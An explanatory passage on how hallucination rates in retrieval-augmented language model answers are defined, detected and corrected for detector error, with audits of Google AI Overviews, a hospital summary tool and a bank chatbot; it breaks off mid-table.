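A response rate rises with length even if a model becomes no less careful. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and the claims fail independently of one another, an answer with n claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability

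1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the response rate (the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim) is 9.6% for answers with 5 claims, 33.2% for those with 20 and 63.6% for those with 50. A vendor could therefore lower its response rate by making answers shorter, and a system that writes thorough reports will look worse than one that writes single sentences, even if their claim rates are the same.

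In RAGTruth's question-answering task, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both had 0.59 spans per hundred words, but 52% of Llama's answers contained a span, compared with 38% of Mistral's. The counts imply that Llama's answers averaged about 173 words and Mistral's about 102.

The formula assumes that each claim fails independently and with the same probability. RAGTruth's counts allow a rough test of this if we treat each span as an unsupported claim. If spans were distributed randomly across answers, with an average of m per answer, the share of answers with at least one would be close to 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

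| Model and task | Spans per answer | Response rate if spans were random | Actual response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question answering | 1.02 | 64% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B, question answering | 0.60 | 45% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B, data-to-text | 1.72 | 82% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, data-to-text | 2.07 | 87% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B, summarisation | 0.55 | 42% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B, summarisation | 0.88 | 58% | 65% |

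Spans did not occur independently in question answering. All six models had fewer flagged answers than random placement would produce, so their spans must have been clustered. In the other two tasks, the spans of these two models were spread slightly more evenly than chance would predict. Every overview covers much the same attributes, so each has similar opportunities for error. Annotators may also have merged neighbouring errors into one span, which would make the random prediction of flagged answers too low.

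Bunching doesn't prove that one error causes another. Questions also differ in difficulty, and a question whose passages lack half the answer may draw several unsupported statements from a model that makes none elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which deals with factual errors in long answers, sets out three possible reasons why longer answers are less accurate:

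- An early error spreads to later statements.
- The model loses coherence as the text it has to keep track of grows.
- The model runs out of facts it is sure of and turns to shakier ones.

Only spreading errors would make one claim's failure cause the next. The other two would make errors more likely as the answer goes on, so a single p would be wrong even if claims failed independently. Niu and colleagues found some sign of this increase in question answering and summarisation, where unsupported spans were more common towards the end of the answer. In data-to-text, more of them fell in the first half, where models often got the business's attributes wrong.

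Answers can also contain more unsupported spans when the source is longer. For news summaries, Niu and colleagues found 0.29 spans per answer for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. The other two tasks showed no such trend. Niu and colleagues suggest that the source texts in those tasks are more structured and so don't become harder to understand as they get longer.

So the formula shows which way answer length shifts the response rate, but its percentages don't predict the rate for a particular system. A fair comparison of response rates needs answers to the same questions that are similar in length, or at least a claim rate or span density reported with each response rate.

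### Weighing errors by harm

None of the four rates reflects how serious an error's consequences could be. In the syrup answer, the nine words about cherry flavour make up 90% of the unsupported text, but the single word "20" could double someone's dose. Deleting the sentence about flavour cuts the unsupported word share from 25% to 3.4% and the claim rate from 43% to 20%, while correcting the dose cuts them only to 22.5% and 29%. A developer who could make only one repair would therefore lower both rates more by deleting the flavour sentence and leaving the dangerous error in place.

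Researchers have tried to account for severity as well as count claims. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, has a language model give each claim a severity between 0 and 1. If the wrong dose had severity 1 and each claim about flavour 0.05, the syrup answer's average severity per claim would be 1.1/7, or 0.16. Correcting the dose would lower it to 0.01. Deleting the two flavour claims instead would raise it to 0.20, because the dangerous claim would then be one of five instead of one of seven.

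*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) weights whole documents, in this case texts that a model has rewritten. A language model judges whether a rewrite contains unsupported claims and rates their severity from 1 to 5. The cost is

f × (s̄ − 1)/4

where f is the fraction of rewrites with at least one unsupported claim and s̄ is the mean severity among those rewrites. A system with mild errors (severity 2) in 40% of its documents would have a cost of 0.10, the same as one with the worst errors (severity 5) in 10%. Errors of severity 1 cost nothing, however common they are. Whether those are sensible exchange rates depends on the use. A publisher of game reviews might accept them, but a hospital would probably prefer many mild errors to a few grave ones.

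"Severity" also has several meanings, and few of them refer to harm. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines*, a fabrication is more severe if it is more central to the text. But a wrong allergy warning in the last line of a recipe could be marginal to the text and still be the most dangerous error in it. In *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that describe images, a fabrication is more severe if it is more confident and specific. Niu and colleagues call their evident errors the more severe ones, although they define them as easy to verify, and an error that readers spot at once may do less damage than a subtle one they act on.

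Assigning a harm score requires knowing how people will use the answer, and the weights will always be open to dispute. The score is therefore best published alongside the unweighted counts, with errors sorted by type (doses, dates, asides and so on), so that readers can apply their own weights.

### What a reported rate must state

A reported rate should state at least its unit, denominator and method of averaging, since changing any of them can double a figure or reverse a ranking. The next thing to state is the standard of support. For example, excluding the RAGTruth spans tagged as possibly true (1,928) or as arising from empty data fields (1,642) could lower the corpus's rate from 0.61 spans per hundred words to as few as 0.46.

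A rate should also be reported with the name of whoever judged the answers, especially if the judge was a program. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), one system rewrote unsupported claims, and three language models then each labeled the same original and repaired answers. The response rate fell by 28.4 percentage points with a Qwen model as judge, 20.9 points with a Llama model and 1.5 points with a Gemma model.

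Readers need to know which answers a rate includes. Small exclusions may barely change it. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) lists 899 of Llama 2 13B's 943 RAGTruth summaries, and the response rate moves only from 31.3% to 30.7%. The choice between training and test questions had a larger effect, moving the question-answering rate from 31% to 18%. Whether refusals are counted also affects the rate. If a system declines 50 of 100 questions and makes unsupported statements in 10 of its other replies, its response rate is 10% of all replies but 20% of attempted answers.

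Results for different tasks should be reported separately. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends this for testing detectors on RAGTruth, and the same reasoning applies to error rates, because a combined rate depends on how many answers of each kind the corpus contains. The paper also notes that RAGTruth has only one randomly sampled answer from each model to each prompt. A small difference between two models may therefore be due to chance, since a model might avoid a recorded error on most other attempts, or make an error where the recorded answer has none.

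A percentage needs context to be usable. For example, human annotators marked errors in 875 RAGTruth test answers to everyday questions, counting true but unsupported statements as errors. The answers were written by six models from 2023 and averaged 131.5 words. The annotators marked 5.4% of all words, or an average of 4.1% per answer.

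## How programs find unsupported spans

Having two people read every answer is too slow for a developer who wants a new error rate after each change to a system. Many developers instead use detectors, programs that mark unsupported spans, claims or whole answers. Detectors also make mistakes, which carry over into any error rate calculated from their marks.

### Splitting an answer into claims

RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' detector, uses a general language model as its judge (by default OpenAI's GPT-4o mini). It first splits the answer into sentences, and the judge rewrites each sentence as separate claims. The judge's input at this stage excludes the retrieved text, so that text can't influence the wording of the claims. The program also records which sentence each claim came from.

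Next, the program cuts the retrieved text into chunks, normally of 25 sentences, with 10 sentences shared between neighbours. The judge compares every claim with every chunk, each time labelling the claim supported, contradicted or baseless. The claim's provisional overall label is "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts it, "supported" if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and "baseless" otherwise. Yu and colleagues use chunks because a judge that reads a long text all at once may miss a subtle contradiction.

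The judge then checks each claim again, this time against the full text. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points the judge to that chunk. Otherwise, the judge searches the full text without a hint.

The free-trial answer shows why the second check is needed. In their illustration, Yu and colleagues use two-sentence chunks, so the four sentences of policy make three chunks. The claim about the seven-day extension needs three sentences to support it, and no chunk contains all three, so the first check labels the claim baseless. The full-text check corrects the label to supported. Both checks label the promise of email support baseless.

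Finally, the program uses the recorded sentence to locate each unsupported claim in the answer. The marked span is often about as long as the sentence, even if only one word is wrong.

About a third of the answers that RT4CHART flagged were false alarms when each chunk had 15 sentences, compared with 23% when each had 25. Checking an answer costs about one cent.

### Scoring words and sentences

LettuceDetect, an open-source detector from 2025, classifies each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, without splitting the answer into claims. It does this with a small language model that reads the question, the retrieved text and the answer together. The program then joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a span. The model was trained on RAGTruth, where the annotators' marks provided the right label for every token.

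A token classifier like this can mark a single word, and it takes little compute to run because it doesn't generate text. But it gives no evidence for its marks, so a user sees that "verification is not required" is suspect but not which line of the policy contradicts it.

Yamada and Arase designed a word-level detector that points to evidence. It hides one word of the answer at a time and looks for the token in the retrieved text that best fits the gap. A good fit suggests that the text supports the word, and the matching token shows where. If the best fit scores below a threshold, the detector flags the word.

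It is also possible to look for unsupported sentences without any labelled examples. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, had a language model compute how likely each sentence of an answer was with the retrieved text and without it. For a sentence of n tokens, the difference is

gap = (1/n) × Σ [log p(yₜ | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

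where x is the question, z the retrieved text and yₜ the token at position t. A sentence that draws on the text should become much less likely when the text is removed, so a small gap is suspicious. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, look for a similar dependence in a model's internal representations.

Bouke measured how often the gap gave a random unsupported sentence a more suspicious score than a random supported one. It did so 72% of the time with a small model and 75% with a larger one, compared with 50% for guessing and 85% for a language model prompted to judge each sentence. The small model used about 1/47 of the judge's computation. However, MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model, reached 83% with less than twice the small model's computation, so the gap's main attraction is that it needs no training.

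The method has two weaknesses. If the model learned a fact in training, a supported sentence stating that fact stays almost as likely when the text is removed, so the method may wrongly flag it. An unsupported sentence on the same topic as the text may become much less likely when the text is removed, so the method may miss it.

### Precision, recall and span F1

Researchers test a detector by comparing its marks with those of human annotators, usually character by character. Let D be the set of characters the detector marked, G the set the annotators marked, and |D ∩ G| the number both marked.

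precision = |D ∩ G| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ G| / |G|

span F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the annotators' marks that the detector found. Span F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

The first clause of the cough syrup answer is "Adults should take 20 ml every six hours". The leaflet gives 10 ml, so an annotator marks only "20", which is 2 characters. A detector that marks the whole clause marks 40 characters. Its recall is 2/2, or 100%, but its precision is 2/40, or 5%. Its span F1 is therefore 9.5%, close to the 0% it would score if it had missed the error.

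The other unsupported span in that answer is the 51-character phrase about cherry flavour. A detector that misses the incorrect dose can score higher on the whole answer than one that finds it.

| What the detector marks | Characters marked | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dose clause and the flavour phrase | 91 | 58% | 100% | 74% |
| Only the flavour phrase | 51 | 100% | 96% | 98% |

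Span F1 therefore favours detectors that mark long errors exactly, and it barely measures whether they catch short ones. A detector's score also depends on how long its own marks are. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the larger of the two re-annotated sets, RT4CHART had a precision of 39.9%, a recall of 58.6% and a span F1 of 47.5%. LettuceDetect had a higher precision, 72.7%, but it missed most of the unsupported text, with a recall of 29.4% and a span F1 of 41.9%.

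Precision, recall and F1 can also be calculated for whole answers, where a flagged answer counts as correct if the annotators marked anything in it. A detector can score well on whole answers and still be poor at finding spans. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to list the unsupported spans directly, without splitting the answer into claims, its answer-level F1 on RAGTruth++ was 0.727, not far below the 0.776 of the full RT4CHART, but its span F1 was only 0.081, compared with 0.404.

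### Asking a language model for the spans

Prompting a language model to list the unsupported spans is the easiest method to set up. The prompt contains the question, the retrieved text, the answer and a definition of "unsupported". The model copies out the unsupported words, and a program locates them in the answer. A developer can change the standard of support by rewriting the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need new training examples.

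Prompted models tend to mark too much. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, tested several on RAGTruth's original labels, with all characters pooled.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of characters a detector marked for each character the annotators marked. For GPT-5 this ratio is 2.3, so a share of unsupported words based on its marks would be more than twice the annotators' figure.

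The annotators missed many unsupported spans, so when a detector correctly marks one of these, it is counted as an error and lowers the detector's measured precision. LettuceDetect's precision rises when its marks are compared with more complete labels.

| Labels | LettuceDetect's precision | LettuceDetect's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth | 64.9% | 54.0% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 72.7% | 29.4% |
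| RAGTruth++ | 91.2% | 13.5% |

The last row is an extreme case because the answers in RAGTruth++ originally had unusually few marked spans. Still, many of LettuceDetect's apparent false alarms were probably real errors, and it missed many more. A classifier trained on the original labels learns both what the annotators marked and what they let pass, which raises its score on the original test set. GPT-5 didn't have this advantage, so its true precision is probably higher than 30.7%, though nobody in these studies measured it against the fuller labels.

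### Training a detector to reason

Two detectors from 2026 use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Each detector writes out its reasoning before listing the unsupported spans, and can learn from its own attempts instead of imitating a fixed explanation.

Dong and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. It first learned from about 5,000 worked examples, and then practised on another 10,000 RAGTruth answers. In the standard version of this training, the model makes eight attempts at each answer. Every attempt earns a reward R equal to its span F1, or 1 if it correctly marks nothing. The training then calculates how much better each attempt was than the rest of its group:

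Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all eight attempts at a hard example get a reward of zero, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. The reward is also erratic for short spans, where marking one extra word can cut the span F1 from 1.0 to 0.2.

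SOPO, the method Dong and colleagues propose, adds hints from a larger "teacher" model. When an attempt scores below 0.6, the teacher may use the annotators' labels to write a hint that points out the first faulty step in the reasoning and includes a leading question without giving away the answer. The smaller model then tries again, for up to six turns. Each extra turn lowers the reward by 20%, so an average score of 0.65 over two turns counts as 0.52. Without this penalty, the model could learn to rely on hints, which it doesn't get after training.

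The finished detector reached a span F1 of 63.3% on RAGTruth. The same model scored 61.7% when trained with hints that gave away facts from the answer, 60.2% after reinforcement learning without hints, and 58.7% after learning only from worked examples. Over ten repeated test runs, the finished detector's advantage over training without hints averaged 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.6. The repeats all used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

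Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RLSeek*, found that wrong verdicts from reasoning detectors were strongly associated with reasoning that didn't quote the retrieved text or check the claim against it. Their training therefore requires the detector to quote a relevant passage at every checking step, and they report consistent improvements on RAGTruth and a second dataset. The quotations should also help a human reviewer see whether the detector relied on the wrong sentence.

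Both methods still learn from human labels. Dong and colleagues stop giving hints once an attempt reaches a score of 0.6, instead of aiming for a perfect match, partly to keep the model from learning the annotators' mistakes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Huang and Lane used the six datasets in SHAM-Bench to test how well three detectors handle text unlike their training examples. Two were trained on RAGTruth: LettuceDetect, and a version of Llama 2 13B that Niu and colleagues trained to write out the unsupported spans. The third, GPT-5 mini, was given only a prompt. The table gives the average span F1 per answer.

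| Task | Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect | GPT-5 mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with passages (all RAGTruth) | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.603 |
| Data-to-text (all RAGTruth) | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.528 |
| Summarisation (partly RAGTruth) | 0.469 | 0.541 | 0.495 |
| Open questions | 0.367 | 0.324 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.198 | 0.525 |
| Translation | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.435 |
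| Mean of the six tasks | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.498 |

The trained detectors lead on RAGTruth answers, and GPT-5 mini leads on the three tasks that include no RAGTruth answers. The same pattern holds within summarization. Llama 2 13B scores 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.323 on FaithBench's, where GPT-5 mini scores 0.387.

Part of the reason is that a trained detector learns how common errors are in its training data. RAGTruth summaries contain few errors, so a detector trained on them marks too little in text that has many errors. Huang and Lane found the opposite fault in a detector trained on PsiloQA, a dataset in which 96% of the English training answers contain an error. It flagged so many faultless answers in RAGTruth's question answering that it scored 0.072.

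However, a program that never marked anything would apparently score about 0.82, just below LettuceDetect and well above GPT-5 mini. Huang and Lane calculate span F1 for each answer and average the results. They appear to give an answer with no unsupported spans a score of 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 otherwise, and about 82% of the answers in the RAGTruth question-answering test set have no spans labeled as unsupported.

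Pooling the characters of all answers removes this effect, because a program that marks nothing then has a recall of zero. On almost the same question-answering set, Dong and colleagues report a pooled span F1 of 64.4% for LettuceDetect and 47.2% for GPT-5 mini. The trained detector still scores higher, but much less of its score comes from marking nothing in answers that have no unsupported spans.

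A prompted model also does much better when it reasons before answering. On answers without marked errors, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 0.67 with reasoning but 0.13 without it, because it kept flagging supported text.

### Wrong values and new topics

Overall recall doesn't show which types of error a detector rarely finds. Yamada and Arase measured their word-hiding detector's recall separately for each RAGTruth category.

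| Type of error | Recall in question answering | Recall in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| Subtle conflict | (none in the test set) | 18.3% |

In question answering, the detector found 82.7% of all unsupported characters but missed most of the text that contradicted the passages. Such conflicts make up only 7.5% of the unsupported characters there, so missing them hardly lowers the total. In summaries they make up about a third, which is one reason overall recall drops to 38.0%.

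The detector misses conflicts because they resemble supported text. Suppose the free-trial answer had given the length as 21 days instead of 14. The policy has a sentence about the trial's length, also in days, so a detector that looks for similar text would find a match for nearly everything around the wrong number, and "21" itself is similar to "14". It would find no match for the invented priority email support, which appears nowhere in the policy.

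Yamada and Arase give an example from a news summary about pharmacists and lethal injection. The article reports that a professional association opposes laws that would require or prohibit pharmacists' participation, but according to the summary, the association "urged" laws prohibiting it. The detector accepted "urged" because it matched "oppose" with a score of 0.787, above the threshold of 0.68. The two verbs have nearly opposite meanings but appear in almost the same context.

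The detector catches some wrong numbers. In one example, a passage about employment law mentioned employers with "four to fifteen" employees, but the answer mentioned "twenty or more". The detector matched "twenty" to "four" with a score of only 0.471, so it flagged "twenty" and also identified the conflicting figure.

Not every method has this weakness. Bouke combined the likelihood gap with a few related measures and found conflicts and baseless additions about equally well, scoring 78% and 77% on the scale where guessing scores 50%. This makes sense because the method doesn't depend on whether similar text exists. If the policy gives 14 days, the sentence "the trial lasts 21 days" may become more likely once the policy is removed, which makes the gap negative. Bouke measured how well the method ranked whole sentences, not character recall, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

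A judge that compares meaning should also do better than a similarity score, but contradictions are still hard to detect. RT4CHART identified a contradiction in 40.9% of the answers that contained one. It may have flagged some of the others as baseless, which would still have warned the user.

Language models also miss claims that stay close to the source text but go slightly too far. RT4CHART sometimes accepts an answer that states as fact something the source hedges. Similarly, Huang and Lane found that overgeneralisations were the largest group of spans that GPT-5 mini missed completely, apart from apparent labelling mistakes.

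### Tests made by inserting errors

Human labels are expensive and inconsistent, so some researchers insert errors into correct answers, which lets them know exactly which characters are wrong. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built 74,285 test and training examples this way, half of them with errors. The examples cover computer code, output from developer tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia articles.

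For code, the correct answer is a real fix that programmers made to a public project. A language model receives the answer with its context and proposes one or two small replacements, such as a wrong value or the name of a function that doesn't exist. A program makes each replacement and records its position. In one example, the program marks only the invented function name `set_active_device`.

The program discards a proposal if

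- the original words occur more than once in the answer, so their position is ambiguous;
- the replacement changes nothing, or changes too much of the answer;
- the invented name already occurs in the context;
- the replacement contains a giveaway such as "incorrect".

About half of the proposals for code passed. The researchers also added the definitions of functions that the correct answer uses, since a detector couldn't otherwise tell a real function from an invented one. They then reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set with a language model's help, removed 23 of them, and tightened the boundaries of 235 spans.

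Detectors designed for ordinary text do badly on this code. LettuceDetect's span F1 was 17%. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model from Nvidia, found 66.5% of the wrong characters when prompted, but only 10.8% of what it marked was actually wrong. Its usual mistake was to flag correct new code as fabricated. A fix has to contain lines that the project doesn't have yet, so a judge must also consider whether those lines follow from the user's request. Explaining this in the prompt raised precision to only 13.2%.

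Kovács and colleagues trained a new detector on all their sources plus RAGTruth and PsiloQA. Its span F1 was 87% for errors inserted into software documentation and 82% for Wikipedia, but 57% for the natural errors in RAGTruth.

Several differences between inserted and natural errors could explain this gap. The instructions require an inserted error to be small and detectable from the context alone, which excludes many doubtful cases, such as the "common route" into Syria. The rest of an answer with an inserted error is correct, whereas a natural answer may depart from its passages for several sentences. Inserted errors also come from only a few models, and a detector trained on them may learn patterns specific to those models.

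Some of the 30-point gap probably comes from differences in the labels rather than from harder errors, because the position of an inserted error is recorded exactly and RAGTruth's labels are inexact. Inserted errors are not always easy to find, since the same detector scored only 60% on code.

Inserted errors are useful for testing whether a detector can find a changed number or an invented name. The researchers chose to put them in half of the examples, so their frequency doesn't show how often a system makes such errors. Kovács and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to measure how common errors are in practice.

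### Correcting a rate for detector error

A detector raises the measured rate with false alarms and lowers it with misses. If its precision and recall are known, the true rate can be calculated:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms and leaves the faulty answers that the detector caught. Dividing by recall adds those that it missed.

On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART has an answer-level precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718. If it flags 40% of a system's answers, the correct flags make up 40% × 0.845, or 33.8%, of all answers. These are 71.8% of the faulty answers, so the true share of faulty answers is 33.8% / 0.718, or 47.1%.

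On RAGTruth-Enhance, the same detector has a precision of 0.781 and a recall of 0.920, so the same 40% would mean a true rate of 34.0%. This is a drop of six points, whereas the other set of labels raises the estimate by seven, so a developer would first have to decide which set is more like the new system's answers.

Precision is especially unlikely to carry over, because it depends on how common errors are. Let π be the true rate, R the recall and q the share of faultless answers that the detector wrongly flags. Then

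precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)q)

If errors are rare, most answers are faultless, and even a small q produces more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose that half of the answers used to measure the detector's precision of 0.845 and recall of 0.718 were faulty. The detector must then have flagged 13.2% of the faultless ones. At the same rates, on 1,000 answers from a better system, of which 50 are faulty, it would flag 36 of the faulty answers and 125 of the other 950, or 161 in all. Its precision would fall from 85% to 22%, although the detector hasn't changed. A developer who used the old precision and recall to estimate the share of faulty answers would report 19%, when the true share is 5%.

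If Yu and colleagues raised the number of faulty answers in RAGTruth-Enhance by 68%, about 62% of its answers are faulty, and RT4CHART's precision and recall imply that it flags roughly 43% of the faultless ones. With GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model, as its judge, recall rises to 0.992 but precision falls to 0.663, close to the 0.62 or so that flagging every answer would give on the same assumption.

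A formula that uses q instead of precision avoids the dependence on how common errors are:

true rate = (flagged rate − q) / (R − q)

For the better system, this gives (16.1% − 13.2%) / (71.8% − 13.2%) = 5%, which is correct. But the result is sensitive to q when errors are rare. If the developer thought q was 10% instead of 13.2%, the estimate would be 10%, twice the true rate.

Both q and recall may change for a new system. Longer answers give the detector more claims to flag by mistake, which raises q. Recall depends on the kinds of error the system makes. If a newer model invents fewer topics but still gets values wrong, a detector like Yamada and Arase's will miss a larger share of its errors and make the model look better than it is.

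The safest correction uses answers from the system under test. People check a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the unflagged ones, and the developer calculates

true rate = flagged rate × share of flagged answers that are faulty + unflagged rate × share of unflagged answers that are faulty

For the better system, the checkers should find errors in about 22% of the flagged answers and 1.7% of the unflagged ones. The overall error rate is then 16.1% × 22% + 83.9% × 1.7%, or 5%. The sample of unflagged answers has to be large, since 100 of them would include only one or two with errors.

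## How often recent systems add unsupported statements

Published error rates for systems from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to more than 50%. Some studies count claims and others count whole answers, so the figures can't all be compared directly. The most useful figures are for products that people already rely on.

### Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is the answer that Google places above many of its search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes it from web pages, and Google links to the pages it presents as sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They then downloaded the cited pages and used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning model to split each overview into claims and compare every claim with the full text of all the pages the overview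 cited.

Grok found support for 89.0% of the 98,020 claims. The other 11.0%, about one in nine, fell into three groups.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. The cited pages name other sellers. |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A cited page describes a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. |
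| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. One page gives 2023 and another 2024. |

A checker who needed only one supporting page would pass the last group, which would lower the rate to 9.6%. A stricter checker would also reject the 4.4% of claims that the researchers accepted on loose support, raising the rate to 15.4%. For example, one overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars that a cited page had given for the 2025 ceremony.

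The average overview made 13 claims, and 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. If claims had failed independently, that share would have been closer to 78%, so the unsupported claims cluster, as they did in RAGTruth's question answering. In 64 overviews, none of the claims were supported.

Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and overruled two, both on claims that Grok had wrongly marked as supported. Missing sources are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues didn't download pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. They calculate that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if these pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them.

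That floor is probably too low because it also reclassifies claims as supported when another cited page contradicts them. Under the study's own labels, a supporting video would only move such a claim into the group where sources disagree, which still counts as unsupported. Reclassifying only the claims that no downloaded page mentions gives a floor of about 6.7%.

Some pages had also changed before the researchers fetched them. A weather page, for example, might show a different temperature a few hours after the overview gave the current one. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which is mostly weather forecasts, had support, but the category included only 128 overviews, so it can't explain much of the total. In the other categories, excluding searches for live information such as school closures, 5% to 14% of claims lacked support. Health had the lowest rate, at 5.2%, but included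 only 74 overviews. Trending searches also differ from ordinary ones, and about half of those in the study concerned sport.

A second test appears to give a much worse result. For the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi checked overviews using a standard set of factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two rounds. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the test covered 4,326 searches. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

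The 56% and 11% figures are closer than they look. Oumi counted an answer as ungrounded if the linked websites "did not completely support" it, in the words of the newspaper's report as carried by the Miami Herald, so one unsupported detail was enough. Since 91% of answers were correct and 56% of those were ungrounded, 51% of all answers were correct but ungrounded. This fits Oumi's statement that about half of overviews contained unsupported facts. Xu and colleagues similarly found at least one unsupported claim in 58.1% of overviews. The two studies used different questions and different judges, but both found that at least half of overviews included something their sources did not support.

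A third audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), used Oumi's public classifier HallOumi to compare each statement in answers to medical questions with the pages cited for it. If the readable pages didn't support a statement but another cited page was unavailable, the audit recorded the statement as indeterminate instead of unsupported. It reported statements without any citation separately. In one answer that failed, a parent had asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appears on none of the cited pages.

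This avoids penalizing the overview when the researchers couldn't fetch a page, but it means that only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements could be scored. The rate for the scored half may not hold for the rest, particularly for statements that Google left without a source.

### A hospital system and a bank's customers

Companies rarely publish error rates for the systems they run on private documents. Two recent exceptions come from health care and finance.

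Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offers a tool that summarises a patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across a seven-hospital system in a 2026 preprint, described in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). An automated detector broke 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

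Physicians had checked the detector on only five summaries, containing 295 units. They agreed with it on 97% of the units and disagreed on nine. At the overall rate of 11.79%, the detector would flag only about 35 of those units, so the true rate would be well below 11.79% if most of the nine disagreements were false alarms, and well above it if most were misses.

The tool also read an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls the flagged units "fabricated" but doesn't explain whether the detector searched the whole record or just the notes that the tool had used. If it searched only those notes, a flagged detail could still be in the record. The rate also doesn't count important information that the tool left out from the other 94%. When the researchers had the tool write a summary again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning.

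The financial figure comes from Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, a test set for error detectors in Korean finance. Its appendix contains results from a field test of a working customer service system, whose name and underlying model the researchers don't give. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind, including outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts then inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The published estimate assumes that the rest of the flagged answers had the same share:

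(960 × 224/434) / 2,265 = 21.9%

Cho and colleagues don't describe the 434 as a random sample, so that assumption may not hold. If the experts started with the worst cases, the remaining 526 would contain fewer hallucinations than assumed. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the 526 were hallucinations and 33.1% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but nothing in the published account narrows the range. The calculation is also correct only if the 1,305 unflagged answers contained no hallucinations.

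In 11 of the 224 cases, the system wrongly declined to answer, and in 21 the answer missed the point of the question. Neither error is an unsupported statement, and without these cases the same extrapolation gives 18.8%. Of the remaining 192 cases, 45 contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation. The others added unsupported details or opinions, or answered when the documents lacked the answer.

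The same researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 404 prepared turns of conversation about Korean financial documents, with GPT-5 mini as judge. By the same narrower count, 6.7% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of Gemini's contained unsupported statements. The field test may have had worse results because a working service has to search for passages and handle whatever customers type, whereas the researchers chose the passages for this test themselves. However, the two tests also used different judges.

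### Cited answers to difficult questions

Language models with web search choose their own sources, and they do far worse when questions require specialist detail. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and another model then asked two follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, a judge based on GPT-5 mini took up to five claims from each reply and checked whether the cited source existed and contained the claim.

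With web search, the overall averages are 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. These averages mix two units because the judge scored each programming reply as a whole.

| Model with web search | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Programming (replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
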